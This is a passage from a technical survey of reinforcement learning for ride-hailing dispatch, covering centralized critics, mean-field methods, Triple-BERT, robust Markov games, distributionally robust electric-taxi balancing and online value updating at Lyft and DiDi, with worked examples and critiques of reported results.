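The matching and the linear program both need a central controller at the moment of decision. Another approach, centralized training with decentralized execution, uses shared information only while the agents learn. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. MADDPG, the algorithm by Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions. The agent's own policy $\mu^i$ takes in only its observation $o^i$, and training changes the policy's parameters $\theta^i$ in the direction

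$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\mu^i(o^i)\;\nabla_{a^i}Q^i(o^1,\dots,o^N,a^1,\dots,a^N)\right]$$

The first factor is the change in policy that would shift agent $i$'s action slightly. The second is the change in value from that shift if the other agents keep their actions the same.

As in the breakfast example, such a critic can learn a separate value for each combination of actions, so its estimates don't become outdated when the other agents change how they act. The policy updates can still be noisy, as Lowe and colleagues' gradient example shows.

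The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent's observation has ten numbers and its action has two, a critic for ten agents has 120 inputs and a critic for 1,000 agents has 12,000. With one critic per agent, the total rises from 1,200 inputs to 12 million. The number of joint actions grows even faster, reaching $7^{1000}$ for a thousand vehicles with seven possible moves each. A neural network doesn't have to list all these combinations, but its training covers only a tiny share of them. The number of working drivers also changes throughout the day, so a critic with a fixed number of inputs doesn't fit the problem.

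### Replacing the crowd with an average

Mean-field learning keeps the input small by summarizing the other agents. Li, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it for dispatch. Their critic estimates

$$Q(o^i,a^i,\bar a^i)$$

where $\bar a^i$ is the number of drivers arriving in the same neighbourhood as driver $i$, divided by the number of orders available to her. With two drivers and three orders, it is 2/3. The critic needs only this one number about the other drivers, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

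In the two-driver example, the ratio is enough to distinguish a crowded cell 1 from an uncrowded one, so mean-field learning removes the same source of outdated estimates as MADDPG's critic does. But the ratio omits who the other drivers are and which order is worth most. Shou and Di, who use the same technique, acknowledge that it may oversimplify how drivers interact.

After training, each driver chooses an order using only her location, the time and the features of nearby orders. Two drivers can therefore choose the same order, and the one who doesn't get it has to choose again. Central matching would prevent this conflict, but drivers who choose for themselves could keep working if the central system failed, which Li and colleagues present as a main advantage.

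They tested the method in a version of Lin and colleagues' simulator with about 7,000 drivers. Compared with random assignment, the mean-field method raised the total value of served orders by 7.8%, independent learning by 6.3%, and a rule that serves the most expensive orders first by 4.8%. The rule served 6.2% fewer orders than random assignment, while the mean-field method served 5.4% more and independent learning 4.7% more. The mean-field method still performed best when the researchers cut the number of orders to a tenth.

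Information about crowding thus added 1.5 percentage points to a method that already worked. Both learners received a small reward for choosing destinations with more orders than drivers, so even the independent one had some incentive to avoid crowds. None of the methods used learned values to match drivers and orders centrally, so the experiment doesn't show whether mean-field learning can replace that approach.

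Li and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of mean-field learning converges under strict conditions. At every stage, the equilibrium must be either the best possible outcome for every agent or a point where no agent loses if others deviate. The selfish equilibrium in the ten-driver example meets neither condition, because a driver in A would earn more if others left and less if another driver joined.

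### Changing what drivers earn

A company can program robotaxis to maximize the fleet's total income, but human drivers care about their own. Shou and Di therefore let simulated drivers maximize their own earnings and change what each choice pays. In their earlier example, both drivers headed for a 7-dollar ride and left a 3-dollar ride unserved. If the platform deducts 1.10 dollars from the larger fare, a half chance of getting it is worth an average of 2.95 dollars, so one driver takes the 3-dollar ride instead.

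Their larger example has ten drivers, five requests worth 10 dollars in one area and two worth 4.90 in another. Without a charge, all ten drivers go to the first area, where they expect 5 dollars each, and the platform serves only 71.4% of requests. To spread them out, it takes a share of the fare wherever drivers outnumber requests:

$$\text{charge}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{\text{requests}}{\text{drivers}}\right)$$

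With $\alpha=0.58$, eight drivers in the first area pay a charge of about 22% and expect just under 4.90 dollars each. Two drivers therefore prefer the second area, and the platform serves every request.

The charge removes the loss caused by drivers acting selfishly, but the drivers do not benefit. Total fares rise from 50 to 59.80 dollars, but the platform keeps about 10.90, which leaves the drivers together with about 48.90 dollars, slightly less than before. They would be better off only if the platform gave some of the money back without drawing them to the crowded area again.

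Outside such small examples, the best charge is hard to calculate. Shou and Di use Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new charge to try based on the results of all the earlier ones. For each charge, they train the drivers with mean-field learning until their behaviour settles. The method takes a lot of computing and requires a model of how drivers will respond to pay.

In the ten-driver example, the method found nearly the right charge, but it raised the platform's score by only 4.0%, from 0.83 without a charge to 0.86, while the calculated optimum is 0.93. The score gives 60% of the weight to the share of requests served and 40% to keeping charges low. Shou and Di suggest that randomness in the learned policy explains the gap. If each driver independently goes to the second area with probability 20%, two go on average, but 10.7% of the time nobody does, and the drivers serve an average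 of about 6.5 of the seven requests. Even when a charge produces the right average, the number of drivers who go can vary in this way, whereas central matching can assign exactly two.

Shou and Di also applied the method to 12,000 yellow and 5,000 green taxis in New York, with a toll for entering the central business district. The best toll, $5.10, improved the city's objective by 7.9%. That objective combines the share of taxis in the district with subway crowding, so the improvement does not mean that drivers earned more or that more passengers got a taxi.

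### Does dispatch need multi-agent learning?

Zhao and Li (2025), in *Triple-BERT*, argue that one central agent plans better than many separate learners. Their network takes in the state of every driver and every open order. It compares them all with one another using self-attention, a technique from language models, so the score for matching a driver with an order can depend on all the other drivers and orders.

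With 1,000 drivers and ten orders, there are about $10^{30}$ possible assignments. Rather than score each one, the network gives every driver a probability $P_{ij}$ for each order and one for taking no order, 11,000 numbers in all. The platform then chooses the assignment with the largest sum of $\log P_{ij}$, with at most one driver per order. DiDi uses the same kind of matching with different weights.

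The main difference is that the critic is trained to score the whole assignment by the fleet's total reward. In principle, it can therefore learn that twenty trips to the same place have a combined value of less than twenty times that of one trip, which DiDi's sum of separate values cannot represent.

Central training, however, has far less data to learn from. A simulated half-hour contains 30 decisions, which gives a central agent 30 records, while treating 1,000 drivers as separate agents gives up to 30,000. Zhao and Li therefore train part of Triple-BERT's network with independent learning first, then train all of it centrally. Without the first stage, training did not converge and the result was worse than every baseline. Zhao and Li say that Triple-BERT is a single-agent method that depends on multi-agent pre-training.

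Triple-BERT's reported gain of 11.95% is over CEVD, the best of five earlier methods, in test periods from the same day as the training data. Triple-BERT served 98% of requests, compared with 94% for CEVD, and its average pickup time was 5.7 minutes, compared with 7.4. CEVD already combines each driver's values with those of neighbouring drivers before a central matching step, so this is not a comparison with drivers deciding separately.

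A comparison with DeepPool, which uses independent learning, is more informative. DeepPool also ends with central matching in these tests, so it closely resembles DiDi's approach of learning individual values and then matching on them. Zhao and Li additionally gave the earlier methods Triple-BERT's encoder, the part of the network that processes the raw information about drivers and orders. These are the rewards for the half-hour used in training:

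| Method | Plain encoder | Triple-BERT's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPool | 13,332 | 14,570 |
| CEVD | 13,746 | 13,724 |
| Triple-BERT | 14,967 | 15,388 |

With its usual encoder, Triple-BERT earned 15.4% more than the plain version of DeepPool. The difference fell to 5.6% when DeepPool used the same encoder, so much of the original gap came from how the network processed its inputs. DeepPool with that encoder also beat all four other earlier methods, which share more information between drivers. Central training still seems to help, since Triple-BERT earned 12.3% more than DeepPool when both used the plain encoder.

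Other differences make the size of the benefit uncertain. Triple-BERT has about 16 million parameters, while the original DeepPool has about 20,000. But size alone doesn't explain the result, because HIVES, another baseline, is about as large as Triple-BERT and did worse than DeepPool. Zhao and Li note that some of the earlier methods came from papers that used simpler rewards, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The comparison also leaves out OSPO, the multi-agent method that Zhao and Li had already tested on the same half-hour of Manhattan demand.

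Triple-BERT's advantage is larger when cars are scarce. For 6,775 orders in half an hour, it earned 18.9% more than CEVD when there were 1,500 drivers and 7.9% more when there were 2,000. As in the ten-driver example, coordination matters less when there are enough drivers to serve almost everyone. In Queens, where trips are more spread out, Triple-BERT's lead over the best earlier method was 4.0%.

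Triple-BERT made each decision in less than 0.2 seconds, which was fast enough, even with 2,000 drivers and 500 orders. But self-attention compares every driver and order with every other, so ten times as many drivers and orders would require about a hundred times as many comparisons. Lin and colleagues' simulation had more than 5,000 idle vehicles at a time and covered a whole day. Triple-BERT's tests provide little evidence about fleets of that size or about where the cars end up hours later.

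Feng and colleagues had already trained a central planner for ride-hailing in 2020 when Zhao and Li called Triple-BERT the first centralized single-agent method for large-scale ride-hailing dispatch. Triple-BERT adds evidence that learning from the fleet's total reward can improve on using individual values, even when both methods use the same kind of matching. It also makes dispatch more dependent on one system that needs complete information about all drivers and orders, a weakness that Zhao and Li leave to future work.

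## Training for the worst case and measuring robustness

Even coordinated cars can end up in the wrong places if demand or traffic differs from what the platform expected. Designers can prepare for such errors by training a robust policy, the one with the best worst-case result over a stated set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set. A robust policy usually performs worse in normal conditions than a policy trained for them, and it protects only against the changes included in the set.

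### Robustness as a curve

Researchers often call a policy robust without saying what it is robust against. Robustness can be measured against a specific disturbance of size $d$, such as a delay of $d$ minutes on a bridge or a share $d$ of drivers who ignore instructions. If $J_\pi(d)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ under that disturbance, the policy's robustness is how $J_\pi(d)$ changes as $d$ grows.

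Suppose a city's airport lies across a bridge. One policy sends idle cars to the airport and earns 100 yuan per car per hour in normal traffic, but loses 10 yuan for every minute of delay on the bridge. Another keeps the cars in the city, where they earn 90 yuan and lose 2 per minute of delay.

| Delay on the bridge | Airport policy | City policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 |
| 1 minute | 90 | 88 |
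| 2 minutes | 80 | 86 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 80 |

A test only in normal traffic would favor the airport policy, which earns 11% more there, but the city policy earns more once the delay exceeds 1.25 minutes. With a five-minute delay, the airport policy earns 50% of what it does in normal traffic, and the city policy earns 89%. These percentages can mislead on their own, since a policy that earned 10 yuan in all conditions would score 100%, so a good test also reports actual earnings. It then compares them with the earnings of a policy retrained for each delay, because some of the loss may be unavoidable.

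Many dispatch papers report a single point on this curve. Triple-BERT, for example, reports its main gain on data from the same day as its training data. The Shenzhen concert test gives two points, one for each burst size.

### The worst-case objective

Robust training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;V_\pi^P$$

where $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set and $V_\pi^P$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the transition rule $P$. The minimum finds the environment in the set that is worst for a given policy, and the maximum picks the policy whose worst result is highest.

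If the set contains all delays from zero to five minutes, the airport policy earns 50 yuan at worst and the city policy earns 80, so the city policy is the robust choice. But suppose the bridge is clear 90% of the time and has a five-minute delay otherwise. The airport policy then averages 95 yuan and the city policy 89. Choosing the city policy costs 6 yuan on average and raises the worst result by 30. If the delay occurred more than 25% of the time, the city policy would also have the higher average.

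The robust choice depends on the set. If the set allowed delays of at most one minute, the airport policy would be the robust choice, with a worst result of 90 yuan against 88.

Robust training sometimes improves performance even in the training environment. It cannot beat the best possible policy there, but learning rarely finds that policy. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots while a second learner pushed them off balance. The resulting policies outperformed ordinary ones even when nothing pushed the robots, perhaps because the pushes had exposed the policies to more varied situations.

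### Robust Markov games

With several agents, each can have its own worst case. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) defines a robust Markov game by giving each agent $i$ an uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i$ and a worst-case value:

$$V^i_{\text{rob}}(s;\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V^i_P(s;\pi)$$

$\pi$ stands for all the agents' policies. In a robust equilibrium, no agent can raise its worst-case value by changing only its own policy. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020) gives a version of Q-learning that finds such an equilibrium under certain conditions. It also reports that a version for larger problems beat several methods that ignore uncertainty, in both cooperative and competitive tests.

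In the two-driver example, suppose a driver's match probability in cell 1 is between 70% and 90% if only one driver goes there, and between 30% and 50% if both go. At the lowest probabilities, going alone is worth 16.7 yuan, going together is worth 12.3 yuan each, and staying is worth 14 yuan. One driver going and one staying is still an equilibrium, so these drivers can plan for the worst case without giving up the best arrangement.

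Most of this work assumes rectangularity, which means the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and joint action. This makes it possible to compute worst-case values one step at a time, but it can be too pessimistic. For example, even if an accident can close only one of two bridges in an evening, the assumption may still allow the closure to move to the other bridge as soon as the cars do.

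Learning in robust games also requires a lot of data, because every added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives the first algorithms for robust games with very many states that provably avoid exponential growth in data needs as agents are added. Their uncertainty sets contain transition rules within a fixed total variation distance of the estimated one, meaning that only a limited share of probability can move to different next states. The proofs rely on linear function approximation, in which values are weighted sums of known features, so the guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks in most dispatch systems.

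Evaluating a policy on the worst case in a set of disturbances is a weak test if the policy trained on that same case. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025), a robust learner outperformed an ordinary one when both faced a worst-case adversary. This confirms that the algorithm optimizes its objective, but a disturbance outside the set would be a harder test.

### ROCOMA and electric taxis

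*A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the robust objective to electric taxis. In its method, ROCOMA, an agent in each region of the city decides what share of its vacant and low-battery cars to send to each neighbouring region. All agents share one reward, which rises as these cars drive less. The policy must also keep a fairness score above a limit. The score drops when regions differ in their ratio of requests to vacant cars or in their share of free charging spots.

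The uncertainty set contains every transition rule of the form

$$P=(1-\delta)\,\tilde p+\delta\,q$$

where $\tilde p$ is the simulator's rule and $q$ can be any rule at all. With $\delta=0.05$, the simulator is right about 95% of the probability, and the other 5% could lead anywhere. At worst it leads to the state with the lowest value, so the value of a state under a policy satisfies

$$V(s)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma(1-\delta)\,V(s')+\gamma\delta\,\min_{x}V(x)\Big]$$

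For example, the car described earlier, with a 5% chance per step of getting stuck permanently, has a value of 10 in training but 6.9 in the worst case.

For each sampled step, ROCOMA compares the quantity in brackets with the critic's estimate of $V(s)$. If the result is better than the estimate, even after allowing for the 5% disaster, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action. The method uses a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. To enforce the fairness limit $b$, it solves

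$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;V_{\text{distance}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(V_{\text{fairness}}(\theta)-b\big)$$

where both values are worst-case values and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. The weight $\lambda$ rises while fairness is below the limit and falls while it is above.

The disaster term in this uncertainty set is the same whatever the agents do, so it can't favour one action over another. The rest is an ordinary problem with a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 instead of 0.99. Without a fairness limit, and with a controller that sees the whole state, the best robust policy would be the best ordinary policy with a planning horizon of about 17 steps instead of 100. The shorter horizon makes the policy less dependent on distant predictions, but doesn't prepare it for a surge in any particular district. This equivalence isn't exact for ROCOMA, which has a fairness limit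 and agents with only local information.

The paper's abstract reports 19.6% more fairness and 75.8% lower rebalancing cost, but it has the two figures the wrong way round. According to the results, distance fell by 19.6% and the fairness score improved by 75.8%. The baseline was the same algorithm, with the same fairness limit and network structure, but without the uncertainty set. He and colleagues tested both in a simulator whose settings, such as those that generate orders, differed from training. They also compared ROCOMA with other methods:

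| Method | Distance driven | Fairness score | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOMA | 206,000 | −292 | 99.8% |
| Equal split between nearby regions | 215,000 | −409 | 99.7% |
| Constrained optimization | 188,000 | −383 | 93.1% |
| MADDPG | 194,000 | −680 | 85.1% |
| No rebalancing | – | −4,318 | 66.9% |

The equal split, which involves no learning, keeps a fifth of the cars in their current region and sends a fifth to each nearby one. It met the fairness limit of −500 and served almost as many requests as ROCOMA, with only 4% more driving. The reported percentages imply that the non-robust baseline had a driving total of about 256,000 and a fairness score of about −1,200, both worse than the equal split. ROCOMA's large gain may therefore come as much from a poorly trained baseline as from robustness.

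He and colleagues don't give the size of the shift or compare the robust and non-robust versions under training conditions. Their results therefore provide only one point on the robustness curve and don't show how much worse the robust version performs on a normal day.

### Sets built from forecast errors

An uncertainty set can also come from past forecasts. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Electric Vehicle Balancing for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses distributionally robust optimization to plan the movements of electric taxis. This method optimizes for the worst probability distribution in a set, which is usually less pessimistic than optimizing for the worst value an uncertain quantity could take, as ordinary robust optimization does.

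Suppose ten cars wait in an area that could have up to 30 requests. In the worst case, the area is 20 cars short. But if past data show that the average is at most 11 requests, demand can reach 30 no more than 37% of the time, and the average shortage can't exceed about 7.3 cars. A planner with this information would send fewer extra cars.

The planner chooses movements $X$ of vacant cars and $Y$ of low-battery cars to solve

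$$\min_{X,Y}\;\max_{F_r\in\mathcal F_r,\;F_c\in\mathcal F_c}\;\mathbb E\,[\,J(X,Y,r,c)\,]$$

where $J$ is the cost, $r$ the number of requests in each region and period, and $c$ the number of cars that finish charging. $\mathcal F_r$ and $\mathcal F_c$ are the sets of possible distributions. An earlier version, *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Electric Vehicle Balancing for Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2020), builds these sets from the errors of a standard forecasting model. For a single region with a typical error of $\sigma$, they contain every distribution of the error $e$ with

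$$(\mathbb E[e])^2\le\gamma_1\sigma^2\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb E[e^2]\le\gamma_2\sigma^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 4 requests, $\gamma_1$ is 0.25 and $\gamma_2$ is 1.5, the forecast can be off by up to 2 requests on average, and the mean squared error can be up to 24. Resampling past errors gives values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for which the set of allowed distributions should include the true one with a chosen probability. The researchers also rewrite the problem as an equivalent convex one, which a computer can solve efficiently.

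On data from Shenzhen's electric taxis, the method reduced the average balancing cost by 14.49% compared with planning that ignored uncertainty. Differences between regions fell by 15.78% for passenger service and by 34.51% for charging. Both versions of the paper report these figures, so they count as one result. They suggest that planning for errors can improve average performance as well as worst-case performance. But the guarantee covers only future errors that resemble past ones, so it might not hold for a kind of event missing from the records, such as a transit strike.

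### Smoother value estimates at DiDi

Designers can also limit how strongly a policy reacts to errors in its inputs. Xiaocheng Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching*, do this in CVNet, the neural network with which DiDi replaced its table of values. They penalize a large Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number $L$ for which

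$$|V(x)-V(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$. In simplified form, training then minimizes the prediction error plus $\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes this as a defence against perturbations and noise.

In the earlier matching of two drivers and two orders, the best assignment was worth 14 yuan and the other 11. If noise lowered only the weight for pairing driver 1 with order Y, the platform would switch to the worse assignment once the drop exceeded 3 yuan. Suppose the network's count of nearby drivers is wrong by five. With $L$ at 0.4 yuan per driver, the estimate can change by at most 2 yuan, so the assignment stays the same. With $L$ at 1, the estimate can change by up to 5 yuan, enough to reverse the assignment.

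The penalty protects against errors in the inputs, but a smooth network can still be wrong everywhere if demand has moved to another district. Too strong a penalty would also erase real differences, such as those between the two sides of a river. DiDi's live tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed. RideGym's results don't either, because Zhao and colleagues left the penalty out of their version of CVNet to give all methods the same training objective.

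### Training against worst-case partners

Worst-case training can also cover the behaviour of other agents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, extend MADDPG so that each agent trains as if all the others were trying to minimize its reward. Finding their worst actions exactly is too hard, so the method, M3DDPG, moves their current actions one small step in the most harmful direction:

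$$\tilde a^{-i}=a^{-i}-\alpha\,\nabla_{a^{-i}}Q^i(o,a^i,a^{-i})$$

where $o$ is the list of all agents' observations and $\alpha$ is the step size.

In the two-driver example, going to cell 1 is worth $17.8-4.4q$ yuan if the other driver goes there with probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.2, going is worth 16.92. A step of size 0.1 raises $q$ to 0.64 and lowers the value to 14.98, so the first driver still goes. A step of size 0.2 raises $q$ to its maximum of 1 and lowers the value to 13.4, so she stays. If both drivers train with the larger step, both stay and together earn 28 yuan instead of 31.8.

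M3DDPG beat existing methods in four games that mix cooperation and competition, but *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found it too pessimistic in experiments on some mixed and fully cooperative tasks. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) describes M3DDPG's improvements as limited to adversarial tasks. Cars in the same fleet are not adversaries, so worst-case training is better suited to preparing for a rival platform. Even a rival, though, wants profit more than it wants to do harm. It could take nearly all of a competitor's passengers by charging 1 yuan a ride, but it would also lose most of its own revenue.

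The single step can also miss the real worst case. *ROMAX* (2021) points out that it finds only a locally bad response, so an agent may still do badly against an opponent with a very different strategy. ROMAX instead solves a simpler problem, a convex relaxation, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the critic's estimate. Neither method covers errors in what an agent observes, which *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) treats as a separate problem.

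### What caution costs a taxi fleet

Renewable Energy Magazine's *Swedish researchers develop optimisation method for driverless electric taxi fleets* (2026) reported in October on doctoral research at Chalmers University of Technology. The main test of the method is in Tingstad Jacobsen, Kulcsár and Lindman (2026), *Combined Stochastic and Robust Optimization for Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand*. A neural network forecasts demand, and an optimizer then plans the cars' trips and charging. The policy is therefore not learned, though the headline of Sandle's *Driverless electric taxi fleets learn to adapt to the unexpected* (Digital Journal, 2026) could suggest that it is.

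The study compares a purely robust planner, one that relies on average forecasts, and a third that combines the two ideas. The third weighs 1,125 possible futures by their probability and allows for travel times and energy use that real trips should exceed at most 20% of the time. All three make a new plan every ten minutes. The researchers simulated one weekday in Chicago with 1,600 cars and one in San Francisco with 500.

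| City and planner | Median wait | 95th percentile wait | Empty repositioning per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, average forecast | 215 s | 872 s | 65.1 km |
| Chicago, robust | 220 s | 822 s | 96.6 km |
| Chicago, combined | 214 s | 767 s | 70.1 km |
| San Francisco, average forecast | 240 s | 584 s | 99.5 km |
| San Francisco, robust | 254 s | 559 s | 124.8 km |
| San Francisco, combined | 229 s | 548 s | 108.5 km |

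Compared with planning for the average forecast, the robust planner shortened the longest waits by about 4–6%, but typical waits became slightly longer and empty repositioning increased by 48% in Chicago and 25% in San Francisco. The combined planner, which applied caution more selectively, had the shortest waits and added much less driving. In San Francisco, removing its allowance for slow trips and high energy use left the median wait unchanged but raised the 95th percentile from 548 to 568 seconds.

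The paper's reported reduction of up to 36% in median waits is relative to a planner with no forecasts. Compared with the average-forecast planner, the combined planner's median wait was less than 5% shorter in San Francisco and practically the same in Chicago. Tingstad Jacobsen and colleagues attribute these small differences partly to frequent replanning, which corrects forecast errors before they have much effect. The percentiles also describe different passengers on a single ordinary day, and robustness could help more on an unusual day.

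The study comes closer to a robustness curve when it varies the cars' energy efficiency. With small batteries in San Francisco, the 95th percentile wait was 440 seconds for the most efficient cars, 452 for a middle type and 2,625 for the least efficient. Testing only the first two types would have missed the sharp increase, which is why a test needs several points.

Computation limits how many possible futures a planner can consider. On a laptop, planning took 17 seconds with 135 futures and almost six minutes with 1,125. Using 1,125 futures shortened the 95th percentile wait by about 2% in both cities and left the median waits unchanged.

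### Changes that the policy itself causes

An uncertainty set based on past data can miss the effects of the new policy. The Shenzhen method forecasts how many cars will finish charging in each region and gives that forecast its own uncertainty set. Suppose 20 cars an hour usually finish in the north of the city, and the set allows for 15 to 25. If the planner starts sending half of them to charge in the south, only 10 finish in the north, which is outside the set. The platform updates its plans with current data, so it would detect the change, but the original worst-case guarantee would not cover it.

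Crowding causes the same problem. Suppose each driver in the two-driver example trains alone, with an uncertainty set that puts the chance of a match in cell 1 between 70% and 90%. Going is worth at least 16.7 yuan, so the robust choice is to go. When both drivers go, the chance falls to 40%, and each earns 13.4 yuan on average. If the set extends down to 40%, both drivers stay. Together they then earn slightly more than if both had gone, but less than if only one had.

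A larger uncertainty set can't solve this, because neither driver's model includes how the result depends on what the other driver does. The robust Markov game includes that dependence, so its uncertainty set only has to cover what remains uncertain once both drivers' actions are known. For a whole fleet, the equivalent is a simulator that recalculates where cars are and how crowded each area is under each policy, then adds uncertainty about weather, events and rivals. Without such a simulator, a platform can introduce the policy gradually and rebuild the uncertainty set from the new records at each stage.

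## Policies that keep adapting after deployment

Robust training produces a policy before anyone knows which conditions it will face. A platform can also keep updating the policy while it runs, training it on the resulting trips. These updates can correct errors that no uncertainty set covered. But they are late and noisy, and they make the platform another agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

### Learning from each trip

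DiDi's first learned dispatcher estimated its values from old records and then left them alone until the next estimate. Online value updating applies the same formula, the temporal-difference update, continuously during operation:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the driver's place and time, $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip, and $s'$ is where and when the trip ends. The term in brackets is the difference between what the trip now appears to be worth and the old estimate.

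Suppose downtown has a value of 100 yuan, and a driver there gets a trip that pays 20 and ends in an area worth 90 after discounting. The trip is worth 110, which is 10 more than downtown's current value. With $\alpha=0.1$, downtown's value rises by a tenth of that difference, to 101. The platform can make this update before the driver's shift ends, because the destination's value is an estimate of what she will earn later.

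*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Lyft that also updates its values while drivers wait, treating every four seconds of idling as a short trip with no fare. If the discount over four seconds is 0.999 and $\alpha$ is again 0.1, each such update lowers downtown's value by 0.01%. One driver who waits ten minutes lowers it from 100 to 98.5, and twenty such drivers lower it to about 74.

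Values that update online respond to crowding even if the formula doesn't count other drivers, but only once drivers are already idle. If twenty trips are heading downtown at once, the platform has matched each of them using the old value.

### How large a step to take

The step size $\alpha$ determines how quickly the estimate follows a change and how much it jumps around when nothing has changed. Suppose a concert raises an area's true value from 100 to 150 yuan, and single outcomes vary around the true value with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 30. After $n$ outcomes, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original error is left on average. Once the estimate has caught up, noise keeps it away from the true value by a typical amount of

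$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

| Step size | Outcomes needed to close 90% of the gap | Time at 30 outcomes an hour | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 minutes | 17.3 yuan |
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 minutes | 6.9 yuan |
| 0.01 | 230 | 7 hours 40 minutes | 2.1 yuan |

With the smallest step, the estimate doesn't catch up until long after the concert crowd has gone home. The largest step lets it catch up in minutes, but an error of 17 yuan can then easily reverse a choice between two areas whose values differ by 10 yuan.

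The best step size depends on how fast the market changes. If the true value drifts randomly by a typical amount $\delta$ between outcomes, the average squared error is smallest when $\alpha$ is roughly $\delta/\sigma$. For a drift of 1 yuan, the best step is about 0.03, which leaves a typical error of 5.5 yuan, compared with more than 7 yuan for steps of 0.1 or 0.01. A step that suits a quiet Tuesday will therefore be too small on New Year's Eve. Estimates for quiet suburbs also adapt more slowly than those for the centre, because suburbs produce fewer outcomes per hour.

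### Lyft's launch in 2021

Lyft started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic was upsetting the balance between riders and drivers, and launched the new matching in all its service areas in late 2021. The system matches drivers and requests in batches, much as DiDi's does, and gives each possible pairing the weight

$$r+(1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a cancellation and $r$ is the expected fare. Apart from the cancellation term, the main difference from DiDi's earlier matching is that the values change within the day.

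Each value is a weighted sum of parts for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, so a trip from one square also informs estimates for its neighbours. Azagirre and colleagues considered neural networks too opaque for such a critical component. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimated values rose above the previous week's, and they came back down about five days later.

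Lyft tested the system in 2021 with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in blocks of time. After a switch to the new system, most measures took two to three hours to settle because matching can move drivers only to places where riders want to go. The blocks therefore had to be longer than four hours.

Under the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue from millions of additional rides at more than $30 million a year. That figure comes from Lyft's internal models, which extrapolate from a few weeks of tests, and the paper gives no margin of error.

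The trial is good evidence that the new matching system beat the old one, but weaker evidence that constant updating helped. The old system did not look ahead, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of using values from the benefit of updating them. Values that were never updated might have produced much of the gain.

### DiDi's safeguards

The DiDi system that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested in five cities is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of places under the matching rule currently in use. It matches drivers every two seconds and updates the values every ten seconds. The values depend only on location, and the updates adjust them as the time of day changes.

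The platform updates the values before it knows whether a trip will take place, because fast feedback on every order was too hard to build. It weights each update by an estimated probability that the trip will be completed. In the downtown example, if that probability is 80% and a cancellation leaves the driver where she was, the expected outcome is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108 instead of 110. The probability comes from a model trained on historical data, so this part of the system does not adapt. If drivers suddenly began refusing more trips, the values would reflect the change mainly through longer waits.

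A second safeguard smooths fares so that temporary promotions don't distort the values. If the smoothed fare for an area is 20 yuan and each new fare counts for 10%, a single fare of 40 yuan raises it only to 22 yuan. Smoothing also makes the system respond more slowly when fares have risen permanently. In simulation, the system completed a smaller share of trips than an earlier online version early in the day and a larger share during busy hours. The researchers suspect that smoothing and the cautious updates slow learning at first.

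The third safeguard puts fares and values on a common scale and shifts weight between them over the day. The values start at zero, so early matches rely more on fares. In one city, the weight on fares fell from 43% at the start of the day to less than 1% at the end. A fourth mechanism, meant to drop pairings likely to end in cancellation, never went into large-scale use because the infrastructure couldn't easily supply the live performance data it needed.

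Total driver income rose by an average of 1.34% across five cities, weighted by the number of requests. Two large cities supplied 86% of those requests. The five cities' results were +1.98%, +1.26%, +0.28%, +0.15% and −0.74%, an unweighted average of about 0.6%. The researchers suggest that drivers and requests are too sparse in small cities for looking ahead to help much.

After the trial, DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in one large city. A comparison with 36 other cities put the improvement there at 5.3%. This is much weaker evidence than the alternating test because it covers only one city, soon after launch, and uses an unspecified mix of performance measures.

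DiDi's simulations come closer to isolating the benefit of constant updating, because they include a frozen neural network trained on historical data. These are the gains in driver income over a rule that minimizes pickup distance:

| City | Frozen network | Earlier online version | New online version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
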